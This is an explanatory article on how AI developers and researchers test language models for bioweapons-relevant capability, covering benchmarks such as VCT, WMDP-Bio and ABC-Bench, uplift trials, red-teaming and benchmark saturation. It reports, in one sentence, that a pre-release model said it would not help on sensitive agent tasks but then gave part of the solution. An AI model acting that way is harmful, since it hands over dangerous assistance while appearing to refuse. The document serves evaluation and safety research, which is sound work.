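# Saturated biorisk benchmarks and what they say about real-world bioweapons capability

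## How AI models are tested for bioweapons risk

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from large amounts of text, much of it scientific, and can answer questions about virology fluently. The companies that build them therefore test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish some of the results in a system card, also called a model card, which is the report released with a new model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has noted that every leading AI developer's safety framework mentions biological risk, or "biorisk".

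Models now match or beat human specialists on many of the tests whose content researchers have described in public, but it is much less clear what those models can help people do. Most of these tests consist of questions, whereas making a weapon requires someone to obtain materials, work in a laboratory, recover from failed attempts and avoid detection. A model that answers every question correctly might still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience, or it might give them the advice they used to lack.

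### Why language models raise the concern

Biological attacks are very rare, and one common explanation is that the people who would want to carry one out are mostly not the people who could. According to the Transformer article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest biological attack of modern times remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Technical training evidently does not make people want to carry out attacks, but an AI model could give the necessary skill to people who already want to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that there may be many such people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

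The strength of this argument depends on what has been holding attackers back. A model that supplies expertise is dangerous if attackers have lacked expertise, but it changes little if they have lacked motive, money or access to a laboratory.

Early sceptics objected that a chatbot could only tell people what a search engine would have found anyway. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and biorisk testing, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting all the relevant information already put together, and hunting for the pieces and probably failing. A model can also help with troubleshooting, provided the user knows what to ask. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), traces the debate back to a classroom exercise at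 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots took less than an hour to suggest candidate pandemic pathogens and ways to acquire them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added.

Researchers call that added amount uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), beyond what conventional tools already make possible. Uplift therefore depends on the user as well as the model. It can be zero even for a very knowledgeable model if the user could have managed without it or cannot act on its advice.

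### Novices with known threats, experts with new ones

The term "biorisk" covers two different fears. The first is that a novice, meaning a person with little or no laboratory training in biology, will use a model as a tutor and troubleshooter to reproduce a known threat. The second is that a trained and well-equipped team will use a model to create a new one. Amodei's warning includes both, since he adds that experts might become able to cause destruction on a larger scale than before.

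A novice needs nearly everything explained, but the knowledge exists and the model only has to convey it reliably. Experts in the relevant field are already competent, and Chan and colleagues expect them to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. To create a new threat, experts would need design work, which involves another class of software called biological design tools. These predict the structure of proteins or generate new biological sequences. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, knew of no published study in which AI had designed a novel human pathogen from start to finish and experiments had confirmed the result. The boundary between these tools and the models is also becoming less clear. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents (models that carry out multistep tasks with software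 tools) to run the specialised programs for users and explain the output in ordinary language.

A model may give a state laboratory little uplift in relative terms, because the laboratory is already highly capable. Chan and colleagues note, however, that a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms, because the laboratory has the staff and equipment to use it. They add that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, since they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. A trial on novices therefore cannot show what a biology graduate could do with the same model.

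Developers' safety policies follow much the same division. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025) observed in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar lower thresholds, for meaningful help to people with modest resources and some scientific background, and that Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher one, for help to well-resourced experts. According to the essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, those three companies and xAI have all moved to the position that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, but not states, to make biological weapons. A company in that position has to show that its safeguards work, because it can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

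### Four kinds of evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a classification of biological safety tests in December 2024. Its three main categories are benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies. Controlled studies can take place on paper and computer or in a laboratory. This difference matters so much for biology that it makes sense to treat the two separately, which gives four kinds of evidence.

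A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored by a set rule, that is used to compare models. It is easy to repeat, and it is the only one of the four whose results can readily be compared across companies and years. A benchmark is publicly described if its content and method appear in a public paper, even if the questions stay private. (Keeping them private makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training.) Many benchmarks come with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about problems in virology laboratory work, specialists averaged 22.1%. They had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-fields, so the low score is due more to the difficulty of the questions than to a poor match between experts and questions. A model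 can therefore score far above the expert baseline and still get half the questions wrong.

Red-teaming is less structured. Specialists play the part of an attacker, question the model, follow up on its answers and try to get past its safeguards. They can find problems that nobody thought to write a test question about. But the results depend on who the specialists are and how long they spend, which makes it hard to repeat the exercise on the next model and compare. Red-teaming can also overlap with controlled studies. RAND, an American research institute, ran a red-team exercise that compared attack plans written with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable they were.

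In an uplift trial on written plans, one group of people works with a model, a control group works with only the internet, and graders score what each group writes. OpenAI ran an early trial with 100 participants and GPT-4. According to Chan and colleagues, it found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant. Researchers still use this design, but OpenAI's trial and RAND's exercise both used much weaker models, so their results provide little evidence about current ones.

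Researchers calculate uplift in different ways. If the control group scores *c* on average and the group with the model scores *t*, uplift can be the difference, *t* − *c*, or the ratio, *t*/*c*. With scores of 25% and 50%, the difference is 25 percentage points and the ratio is two. Ho and Berg ran into this ambiguity when they tried to interpret Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic had set a fivefold "total uplift" over an internet baseline of 25% as its mark of significant additional risk. Taken literally, that requires a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not stated the range of the scale. It also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which readers had to interpret for themselves. Ho and Berg thought it might be (*t* − *c*)/*t*, the share of the assisted group's score that the control group did not reach. A fivefold ratio gives 0.8 on that formula.

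Laboratory trials keep the two groups but replace the written plan with physical work on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. Biologists call this "wet-lab" work, as opposed to "in silico" work on a computer. Only a wet-lab trial can measure skills people learn by hand, but it costs far more than a set of questions and takes much longer. Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that developers had not included one in their biorisk evaluations, although Anthropic had said it was funding longer studies of laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe a later randomized study with 153 participants and models from mid-2025.

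Results from all of these methods depend on whether the model's safeguards are on, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Developers who want to measure ability therefore often test a version without safeguards, as xAI does. They also often use prompts, tools and further training to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. If elicitation is poor, a low score may understate the model's ability. Separate tests measure how well the safeguards work.

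Another limitation is that a test of hazardous knowledge usually covers one step on the path to a biological attack. The Frontier Model Forum divides this path into six steps: ideas, design, acquisition, production, release and amplifying the effects. Good performance on separate tests of several steps does not show that a person could complete all of them in sequence.

Developers and researchers have relied most on benchmarks, the cheapest method. The Forum's list of public documents on biorisk testing, which it does not claim is complete, has 18 entries from 2023 and 2024. Twelve involve benchmarks, six involve red-teaming and six involve controlled studies, with some entries using two methods. Vaccaro and colleagues object to this balance in AI safety testing generally, and argue that testing should centre on measuring uplift in human users.

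### Epoch AI's survey of eight developers

In June 2025, Ho and Berg published an early systematic comparison, for the research organisation Epoch AI, of the biorisk evaluations reported in eight developers' model cards. They counted a release as reporting evaluations if it included at least a line or two on methods and results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reported evaluations, though Meta said little about those for its Llama 4 models except that they included red-teaming. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biorisk evaluations.

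Benchmarks made up four of Anthropic's ten biorisk evaluations for Claude Opus 4 (40%), two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini (50%), and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). These shares cover only one release per company and depend on how the evaluations are counted. Ho and Berg treated four parts of one benchmark as a single evaluation for Anthropic; counting them separately would raise its share to about 54%. They also defined benchmarks strictly, as closed questions that a computer grades. Including OpenAI's one open-ended test with automatic grading would raise its share to 75%. The figures establish that benchmarks were the most common kind of test, but they are too rough to rank the companies.

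The evaluations outside the public benchmarks were mostly impossible to judge. Developers have a fair reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a dangerous task could help an attacker. But Ho and Berg found omissions that this reason does not cover, such as the range of a scoring scale or the effort put into elicitation. They also noted that companies have an incentive not to find dangerous capabilities in their own models, because doing so creates extra work and delay for them. Outside bodies such as RAND and the UK AI Security Institute do not have that incentive, but they had tested less often, and some of their reports did not name the models. As a result, people rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's private test.

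Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they thought this was plausible enough to largely justify Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

Of the four developers without published results, xAI has clearly changed its practice. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated two months after the survey, gives scores for three biology benchmarks. On VCT, the version of Grok 4 for software developers scored 60% and the consumer version 71%, against the specialists' 22.1%. The comparison is approximate because xAI left out VCT's questions with images. On BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the two versions scored 47% and 44% respectively, against an expert baseline of 38.4%. xAI added that a high score indicates greater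 capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". It has continued the practice with a section on biological and chemical capabilities in its card for the later Grok 4.6.

DeepSeek has published a risk policy but apparently no results from biology tests. In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (South China Morning Post, September 2025), a person familiar with the matter said the company had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks. DeepSeek published its risk-management framework in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will assess chemical and biological risks separately from other dangers, and if a model reaches the global frontier in one of the risk areas, it will restrict the release of the model's weights, the files that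 let anyone download and run it. It will also test models it is considering for such release without the safeguards of its own online service, because people who download a model do not get those safeguards.

No biorisk results from Alibaba or the French developer Mistral are widely known, although a few lines in a technical document would be easy to miss. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released by mid-September 2026, and it could match a published safety result of any kind to only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Some may still have published a biology result on its own, or run tests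 without publishing them.

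## What the public biology benchmarks ask

Three publicly described benchmarks appeared most often in the model cards that Ho and Berg surveyed: the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP-Bio), parts of LAB-Bench, and VCT. WMDP was designed to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, and LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful research assistants. Only VCT was designed to measure how well a model can advise on laboratory work that an attacker might misuse. SecureBio, which built VCT with the Center for AI Safety, has since added more question sets and two collections of tasks for AI agents.

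### WMDP-Bio

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in a model and for testing "unlearning" methods, which alter a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. An unlearning method works if the model's WMDP score falls towards chance while its scores on other tests stay about the same. The team's own method lowered one small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model lost only 1.5 percentage points on a broad test of academic knowledge, but its score on that test's ordinary virology questions fell by more than half. Hazardous and harmless virology knowledge apparently overlap a good deal, at least in that model.

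Academics and consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Because a public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, the writers aimed to test knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Other experts screened the biology questions for sensitive content, and the team removed 122 questions.

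Li and colleagues used those 122 questions to check the public ones. They ran two models on both sets, before and after unlearning, and found similar accuracy on the two sets. This supports their claim that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, though two models are a small sample.

Every question has four options and one correct answer, so a computer can score it. The first version had 1,520 biology questions. The later version has 3,668 questions across biology, chemistry and computer security, of which 1,273 are on biology, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), a paper on unlearning. Li and colleagues compared their altered models with chance and with GPT-4, which they treated as an upper bound. Ho and Berg had to take a human baseline from later publications, including a 2025 RAND report.

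Researchers disagree about how practical the questions are. Li and colleagues say that they cover some tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words), such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions looked more like a science quiz. The format supports Ho and Berg's view, because troubleshooting a failed experiment requires thinking of the right answer, not just recognising it among four options.

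### Four parts of LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, released LAB-Bench in 2024 to test models on the everyday tasks of biological research. Developers have used four parts of it in their biorisk evaluations. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol that contains an error. SeqQA covers reading and manipulating biological sequences such as DNA. Cloning Scenarios uses situations from real projects in which scientists copy and join pieces of DNA, and tests whether the model understands how to plan and interpret that work. In FigQA, the model must interpret a figure from a scientific paper.

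All four are multiple-choice. Laurent, Bou and colleagues, who introduce a harder successor in *LABBench2* (2026), describe this as a concession that made grading easier. They also made concessions by pasting DNA sequences directly into the questions, because the models of the time were poor at handling files, and by showing each figure without the paper around it.

The successor has more than 1,900 tasks and removes most of these simplifications. Models must write their own answers, and in some versions they must find the right figure in a full paper or locate the paper themselves. They must also produce a whole cloning plan, which a program checks, instead of choosing an answer about one. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new tasks than on the corresponding old ones. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic settings, but they also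 wrote many new questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

Ho and Berg took their human baselines for these four parts from the original LAB-Bench paper. Laurent and colleagues repeat that paper's warning about the human evaluation on Cloning Scenarios, so it is risky to rely on the claim that models have passed human level there. Scores can also differ between companies because the tests differ. OpenAI, for instance, wrote its own open-ended version of ProtocolQA, whose scores are not comparable with those on the multiple-choice original.

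ProtocolQA seems the most relevant part to a novice in a laboratory, and it is also the part Ho and Berg object to most. Its questions are based on public protocols with errors planted in them. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the mistakes people really make, and they point out that an attacker could read the correct protocol.

This seriously limits ProtocolQA's use as a measure of risk. A novice with a correct protocol is more likely to fail because of a badly performed step, or a detail the protocol leaves out, than because of an error in the text. ProtocolQA still has some value, since a model that can spot a planted error must know something about what each step is for, and that knowledge would help it diagnose a real failure. But a good score does not show that the model could diagnose a failure when the written instructions are correct. LABBench2 partly addresses the objection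 by including some unpublished protocols, for which no correct version is available to read. Its errors are still planted, though. An expert changes a step so that the experiment would clearly fail, describes the failure and asks for the cause.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT's questions are about experiments that have gone wrong. Scientists often learn to deal with such failures from colleagues and experience, and much of what they learn never reaches a textbook. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team tried to test this kind of knowledge.

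Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. SecureBio required them to have at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged just under six. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. The team then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. Each question describes an experimental situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

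The questions cover "dual-use" virology methods and some closely related ones. Dual-use methods serve beneficial research but could also help someone cause harm. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous even for a private test.

The virologists who set the 22.1% baseline named their own areas of expertise, and SecureBio chose questions to match. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later trial that used VCT with novices.

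The virologists who set the baseline could not consult colleagues, which made the test harder for them. The SecureBio researcher who wrote the account, himself a virologist, recalls that during his PhD, people with a failed experiment would show pictures and notes to several colleagues who knew the technique. VCT's answer key likewise reflects what a few virologists agreed on, but the baseline measures one virologist working alone for at most half an hour. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying the expert consensus. A laboratory group discussing the problem would presumably score higher than 22.1%, so a model that outperforms a lone virologist would not necessarily outperform a well-staffed laboratory.

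### What a guess is worth

The average of 22.1% also looks worse than it is because of how VCT is scored. In the format that SecureBio recommends and used for the baseline, each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

On WMDP-Bio, a person who guesses has one chance in four of being right, so guessing gives 25% on average. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will average 62.5%. On VCT, a guesser has to make a separate true-or-false choice for each statement. With *n* statements, the chance of getting all of them right is (1/2)ⁿ:

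- 4 statements: 1 in 16, or about 6%
- 5 statements: 1 in 32, or about 3%
- 10 statements: 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%

The same arithmetic shows that a virologist can score 22% in this format and still know a great deal about the subject. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and that the judgements are independent. The chance of getting all *n* statements in a question right is then *p*ⁿ. A person who is right about 90% of individual statements would get only 59% of five-statement questions and 35% of ten-statement questions. An average score of 22.1% would correspond to being right about 74% of statements if every question had five, or 86% if every question had ten. These figures are only illustrations, because real questions vary in length and mistakes on related statements tend to go together.

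A score of 40% therefore means something quite different on the two tests. A model could score 40% on WMDP-Bio by knowing one answer in five and guessing the rest, but guessing can explain very little of a 40% score on VCT.

VCT can also run as an ordinary multiple-choice test with a single correct answer, or as an open-ended test that graders mark against a rubric. Ho and Berg note that both were easier for models than the format with several true statements. The open-ended result is surprising, since a model has to produce the answer itself. One likely reason is that graders using a rubric can accept a good answer that does not determine whether every statement on a list is true. Zhang and colleagues supplemented the all-or-nothing score with a more lenient measure, the number of selections someone would have to add or remove to reach the correct set.

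### SecureBio's later question sets

SecureBio modelled two further text-only sets on VCT, which also ask test-takers to select every true statement from a list. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with a small group of pathogens that experts considered especially worrying if misused. Zhang and colleagues report expert averages of 32.5% on MBCT and 31.0% on HPCT. Both are higher than the expert average on VCT, perhaps because the questions are easier, the lists of statements are shorter or the experts were better matched to the questions.

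World Class Biology has 96 questions on subjects such as experimental design and unusual biological mechanisms. SecureBio believes only a handful of leading specialists have the knowledge they call for. Answers are free text, and graders check them against a rubric that lists what an answer must and must not contain. This format makes lucky guesses very unlikely, but the score depends on how well the rubric handles good answers that its writers did not think of.

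Expert baselines are harder to obtain for material this specialised. In its April 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, SecureBio cautions that specialists often answered only some of the questions in a set. On World Class Biology, the model outperformed every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions. With so few answers, the result can depend on whether one question happens to match a specialist's own research. A claim that a model beat every expert on a test is therefore weaker than it sounds unless each expert answered a reasonable number of questions.

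### Tasks for AI agents

Even the hardest of these question sets tests a single exchange. Cai, who works on SecureBio's evaluations, said this of VCT in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Cai also said that each test is meant to measure one specific capability, so that the team can combine tests to suit a particular threat. Two of the newer tests give a model software tools and a task to complete.

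*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets three tasks that each require both biology and programming. One is a DNA design problem, another is a more sensitive design problem, and the third is to write code for a laboratory robot to carry out a standard procedure. The tasks correspond to some, but not all, of the steps on a possible path to harm. A program checks the design or code against criteria fixed in advance, which avoids the judgement calls of human grading.

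The expert baseline for ABC-Bench is unusually well documented. Liu and colleagues recruited people with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of Python programming. Participants received $200 per completed task and had up to five hours for each. To enforce a ban on AI help, the team monitored screenshots and compared submissions with model-generated answers. The experts spent 175 hours in total and averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks.

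Only 9 to 13 people attempted each task, so these averages are imprecise. Some of the experts' errors were programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as bad indentation before scoring, but a good biologist could still lose marks for faulty code. The baseline applies to one person who has to do both the biology and the programming, whereas a real team could split the work between a biologist and a programmer.

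Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for three experiments, and a human assistant passed back any error messages until each script ran. All three experiments produced the intended result, a higher success rate than in the simulated version of the task. The researchers suspect this was because the model did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant made it fix every error. An automatic score can understate what a model achieves with modest human help. The experiments show little about manual skill, because the robot handled the liquids.

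SecureBio's other agent test, ABLE, has nine tasks that take a model through a protein design project using biological design tools, from planning the project to choosing the most promising results. SecureBio scores most of the tasks against reference answers and reports specialist baselines for only three.

Refusals complicate the scoring of the more sensitive sets. Testers can count refused questions as wrong, which mixes ability with caution, or exclude them, which bases the score only on the questions the model answered. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT, so its corrected score is based on a small, unrepresentative set of questions. On some agent tasks, the pre-release GPT-5.5 model said it would not help but then gave part of the solution.

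### How the benchmarks compare

The question sets differ in how close they come to practical work, how directly they relate to harm, and how easily someone could look up the answers.

| Benchmark | Closeness to practical work | Relevance to harm | Looking up the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Mostly recognition of facts | Topics chosen with attackers in mind, most sensitive items removed | Questions are public, and much of the material is online |
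| LAB-Bench parts | Research tasks in simplified form | General biology | Questions are public, as are the correct protocols behind ProtocolQA |
| VCT | Advice on realistic laboratory problems | Dual-use virology, most hazardous items left out | Web searches by non-experts failed |
| MBCT | Advice on common laboratory techniques | Indirect, through general skill | Answers are not public |
| HPCT | Advice on specialised laboratory problems | Pathogens of special concern | Answers are not public |
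| World Class Biology | Expert reasoning and experimental design | Varies with the question | Very rare knowledge, answers not public |
| ABC-Bench | Working designs and code | Steps on a possible path to harm | Two tasks use published methods, the most sensitive one does not |

Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about biorisk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, mainly because it tests tacit knowledge that would matter in practice. That seems right among those three, but SecureBio itself says that VCT does not measure hazardousness as such, because it covers only standard techniques that scientists use every day in beneficial research. HPCT comes closer to the dangerous cases.

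Outsiders can check WMDP more thoroughly than HPCT, although HPCT is more relevant to the threat. Li and colleagues could publish WMDP in full only because they had removed the most sensitive material. HPCT's answers are private, and some models refuse to answer many of its questions.

Benchmark questions that can be answered by looking online pose two problems. First, if the test itself is online, trial participants can find it and models may have trained on it. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found LAB-Bench questions posted in full, and the researchers had to ask them not to look at the answers. Second, uplift is only what a model adds beyond what people can already find on the internet. Li and colleagues acknowledge that several WMDP-Bio topics consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find online. VCT's search test was meant to exclude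 such questions, so a good VCT score is better evidence that a model can offer something a search engine cannot.

Even VCT leaves out much of the practical work a novice would have to do. An expert has already chosen the relevant details and written them into each question. Someone at the bench would first have to notice that something was wrong and work out which details to report, and might then need several rounds of advice and further attempts. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a person to the point of getting stuck, and that VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance.

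## What it means to call a benchmark saturated

People call a benchmark saturated for three reasons. Models may score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for improvement. They may score above the expert baseline, which on a hard test can still mean getting most of the questions wrong. Or the best models may score so similarly that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them.

A benchmark may be called saturated because models outscore experts, because they answer nearly every question correctly, or because their scores are too close to rank them. A test can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Suppose specialists average 22% and the five best models range from 35% to 50%. The models outscore the specialists, but they still miss at least half the questions, and the test can still rank them. If all five models scored about 50%, the test could not rank them, even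 though each would still miss about half the questions.

Writers often move between these meanings without saying so. In the summary of their survey, Ho and Berg wrote that the publicly described biorisk benchmarks had "all rapidly saturated", but further down made an exception for VCT. The summary is correct if "saturated" means "above the expert baseline", but not if it means "close to the maximum", because the best score on VCT was then under 50%.

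### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) formally defines a benchmark as saturated when the differences between the top models' scores are too small to distinguish from noise and those scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching that limit, the benchmark has "stagnated", and a better kind of model might still score higher. The definition does not use expert baselines. Many benchmarks lack a good one, and models' scores can continue to differ long after they have passed it.

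To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark, from *s*₁ (the highest) to *s*₅, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

- The standard error of each score, meaning its expected random error, is SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*), where *m* is an "effective" number of questions. By default, *m* is the square root of the real number.
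- The standard error of the gap between first and fifth place is SE(gap) = √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²).
- The gap relative to its error is *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE(gap).
- The saturation index is exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when all five models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

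The index captures only half of the definition because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models tied at 30% would get the maximum value of 1, although that benchmark would probably count as stagnated under the definition. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against taking a cluster of low scores to mean that models have mastered the task.

The study applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks from many fields and sorted them into five bands of saturation. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, and very high on 14. These counts depend on the choice of *m*. When *m* was the actual number of questions instead of its square root, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though their ranking by saturation changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

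Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but when the researchers analysed many features together, age and size were the two most consistent predictors. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index for the same gap.

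Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that keeping questions private does not by itself prevent saturation. This matters for biology because SecureBio keeps its question sets private. The conclusion may well be right, because a developer can train a model on similar tasks without ever seeing the test. But the study had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, which is too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. There is somewhat better evidence that expert-written benchmarks last longer, since they were less saturated than others of comparable age. This is mildly encouraging for tests such as VCT.

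### The dispute over VCT

Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, published in May 2025, described VCT as saturated because models had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg, who reported this, thought the description was probably a mistake. OpenAI's o3 had the best score at the time, 43.8%. That score would be close to the ceiling only if more than half of the questions were impossible to get right, for instance because the answer key was wrong. Ho and Berg considered even a 50% error rate implausible because experts had reviewed the questions so carefully.

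VCT's all-or-nothing scoring makes such a ceiling more plausible, because a single error in the answer key causes a perfect test-taker to be marked wrong on the whole question. If a fraction *q* of the statements have the wrong answer in the key, and the errors are independent, a perfect test-taker is marked correct on (1 − *q*)ⁿ of the questions with *n* statements. The ceiling falls to 50% if about 13% of statements are wrong in five-statement questions, or about 7% in ten-statement questions. Those rates would be high for a test with several rounds of review, but they are conceivable.

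Later scores showed that Ho and Berg were right. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the full set of questions, including those with images, and it scored 52.0%, so the ceiling in 2025 must have been well above 43.8%. Between those two results, *Biological weapons development*, on the tracking site TakeOverBench, lists Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 48%.

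The comparison with experts did saturate over the same period. According to SecureBio, models began to overtake the average virologist in February 2024, and o3 beat 94% of the virologists. The pre-release GPT-5.5 beat all of them, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier. That is the highest possible percentile, but GPT-5.5 still missed 48% of the questions.

Anthropic's wording makes more sense if VCT was meant to show that a model was weaker than an expert. Nobody could use it for that once the best models had passed the baseline. But it could still show whether one model was better than another, and calling it "saturated" obscures the difference between these two uses.

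### How much a few points mean

VCT has 322 questions, so small differences in scores may be due to chance. If we think of them as a random sample from all the virology questions SecureBio might have asked, the standard error of a score of 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5/322) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 5.5 points either side of the score. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times and gives a much smaller margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, which appears to reflect how much the score varied between runs. Repeating the test gives a precise score on those 322 questions, but it cannot show how the model would do on different ones.

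For two models that both score around 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 3.9 points, so a gap must be nearly 8 points to be significant at the 95% level. The 8.2-point gap between o3 and GPT-5.5 is just large enough, but the 4-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 is not. This test is somewhat too strict because it treats the two results as independent. The models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so comparing them question by question could detect smaller differences.

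The saturation index for VCT depends heavily on *m*. Suppose GPT-5.5 ranked first on the leaderboard and o3 ranked fifth. With the default setting, the 322 questions count as about 18, and the index is 0.78, which is high saturation. With all 322 questions counted, the index is about 0.01, near the bottom of the scale. The default would make a year of real progress look like saturation, so the index is a poor guide to a benchmark of this size unless it is also calculated with the actual number of questions.

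### Higher scores on other versions

Several published VCT scores are well above 52%. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives 65.5%, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, gives 67.4%. Both scores are far higher than GPT-5.5's, but they may not be comparable, because xAI ran the test itself and does not state whether it used the answer format SecureBio recommends, which is harder for models than the alternatives.

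xAI's own scores show how hard it is to compare different versions. The consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71% in 2025, when xAI left out the questions with images. If the scores were comparable, Grok would have got worse at virology over the following year. It is more likely that the conditions changed, since the 2026 cards describe the questions as multimodal, meaning that they combine text and images.

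Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on VCT, on a par with teams of top virologists. The article does not name the models, the answer format or the set of questions. Even 55% is above the best score SecureBio had measured by April 2026, so the figures probably come from an easier version of the test or from models SecureBio had not yet tested. They do not show that models gained several points on the full test. The article also does not explain how the teams were tested, and the usual baseline of 22.1% is for virologists working alone.

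SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard that should make such comparisons easier. It covers nine companies over more than three years, and SecureBio runs each test with the same settings for every model. One of the dashboard's stated purposes is to detect when a benchmark saturates.

### From 2022 to 2026

The best record of the early rise is *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025). Justen tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each benchmark ten times. The top score on the text-only part of VCT rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. Justen lists the other benchmarks as parts of LAB-Bench; PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research; and the biology questions from WMDP and two general academic benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU.

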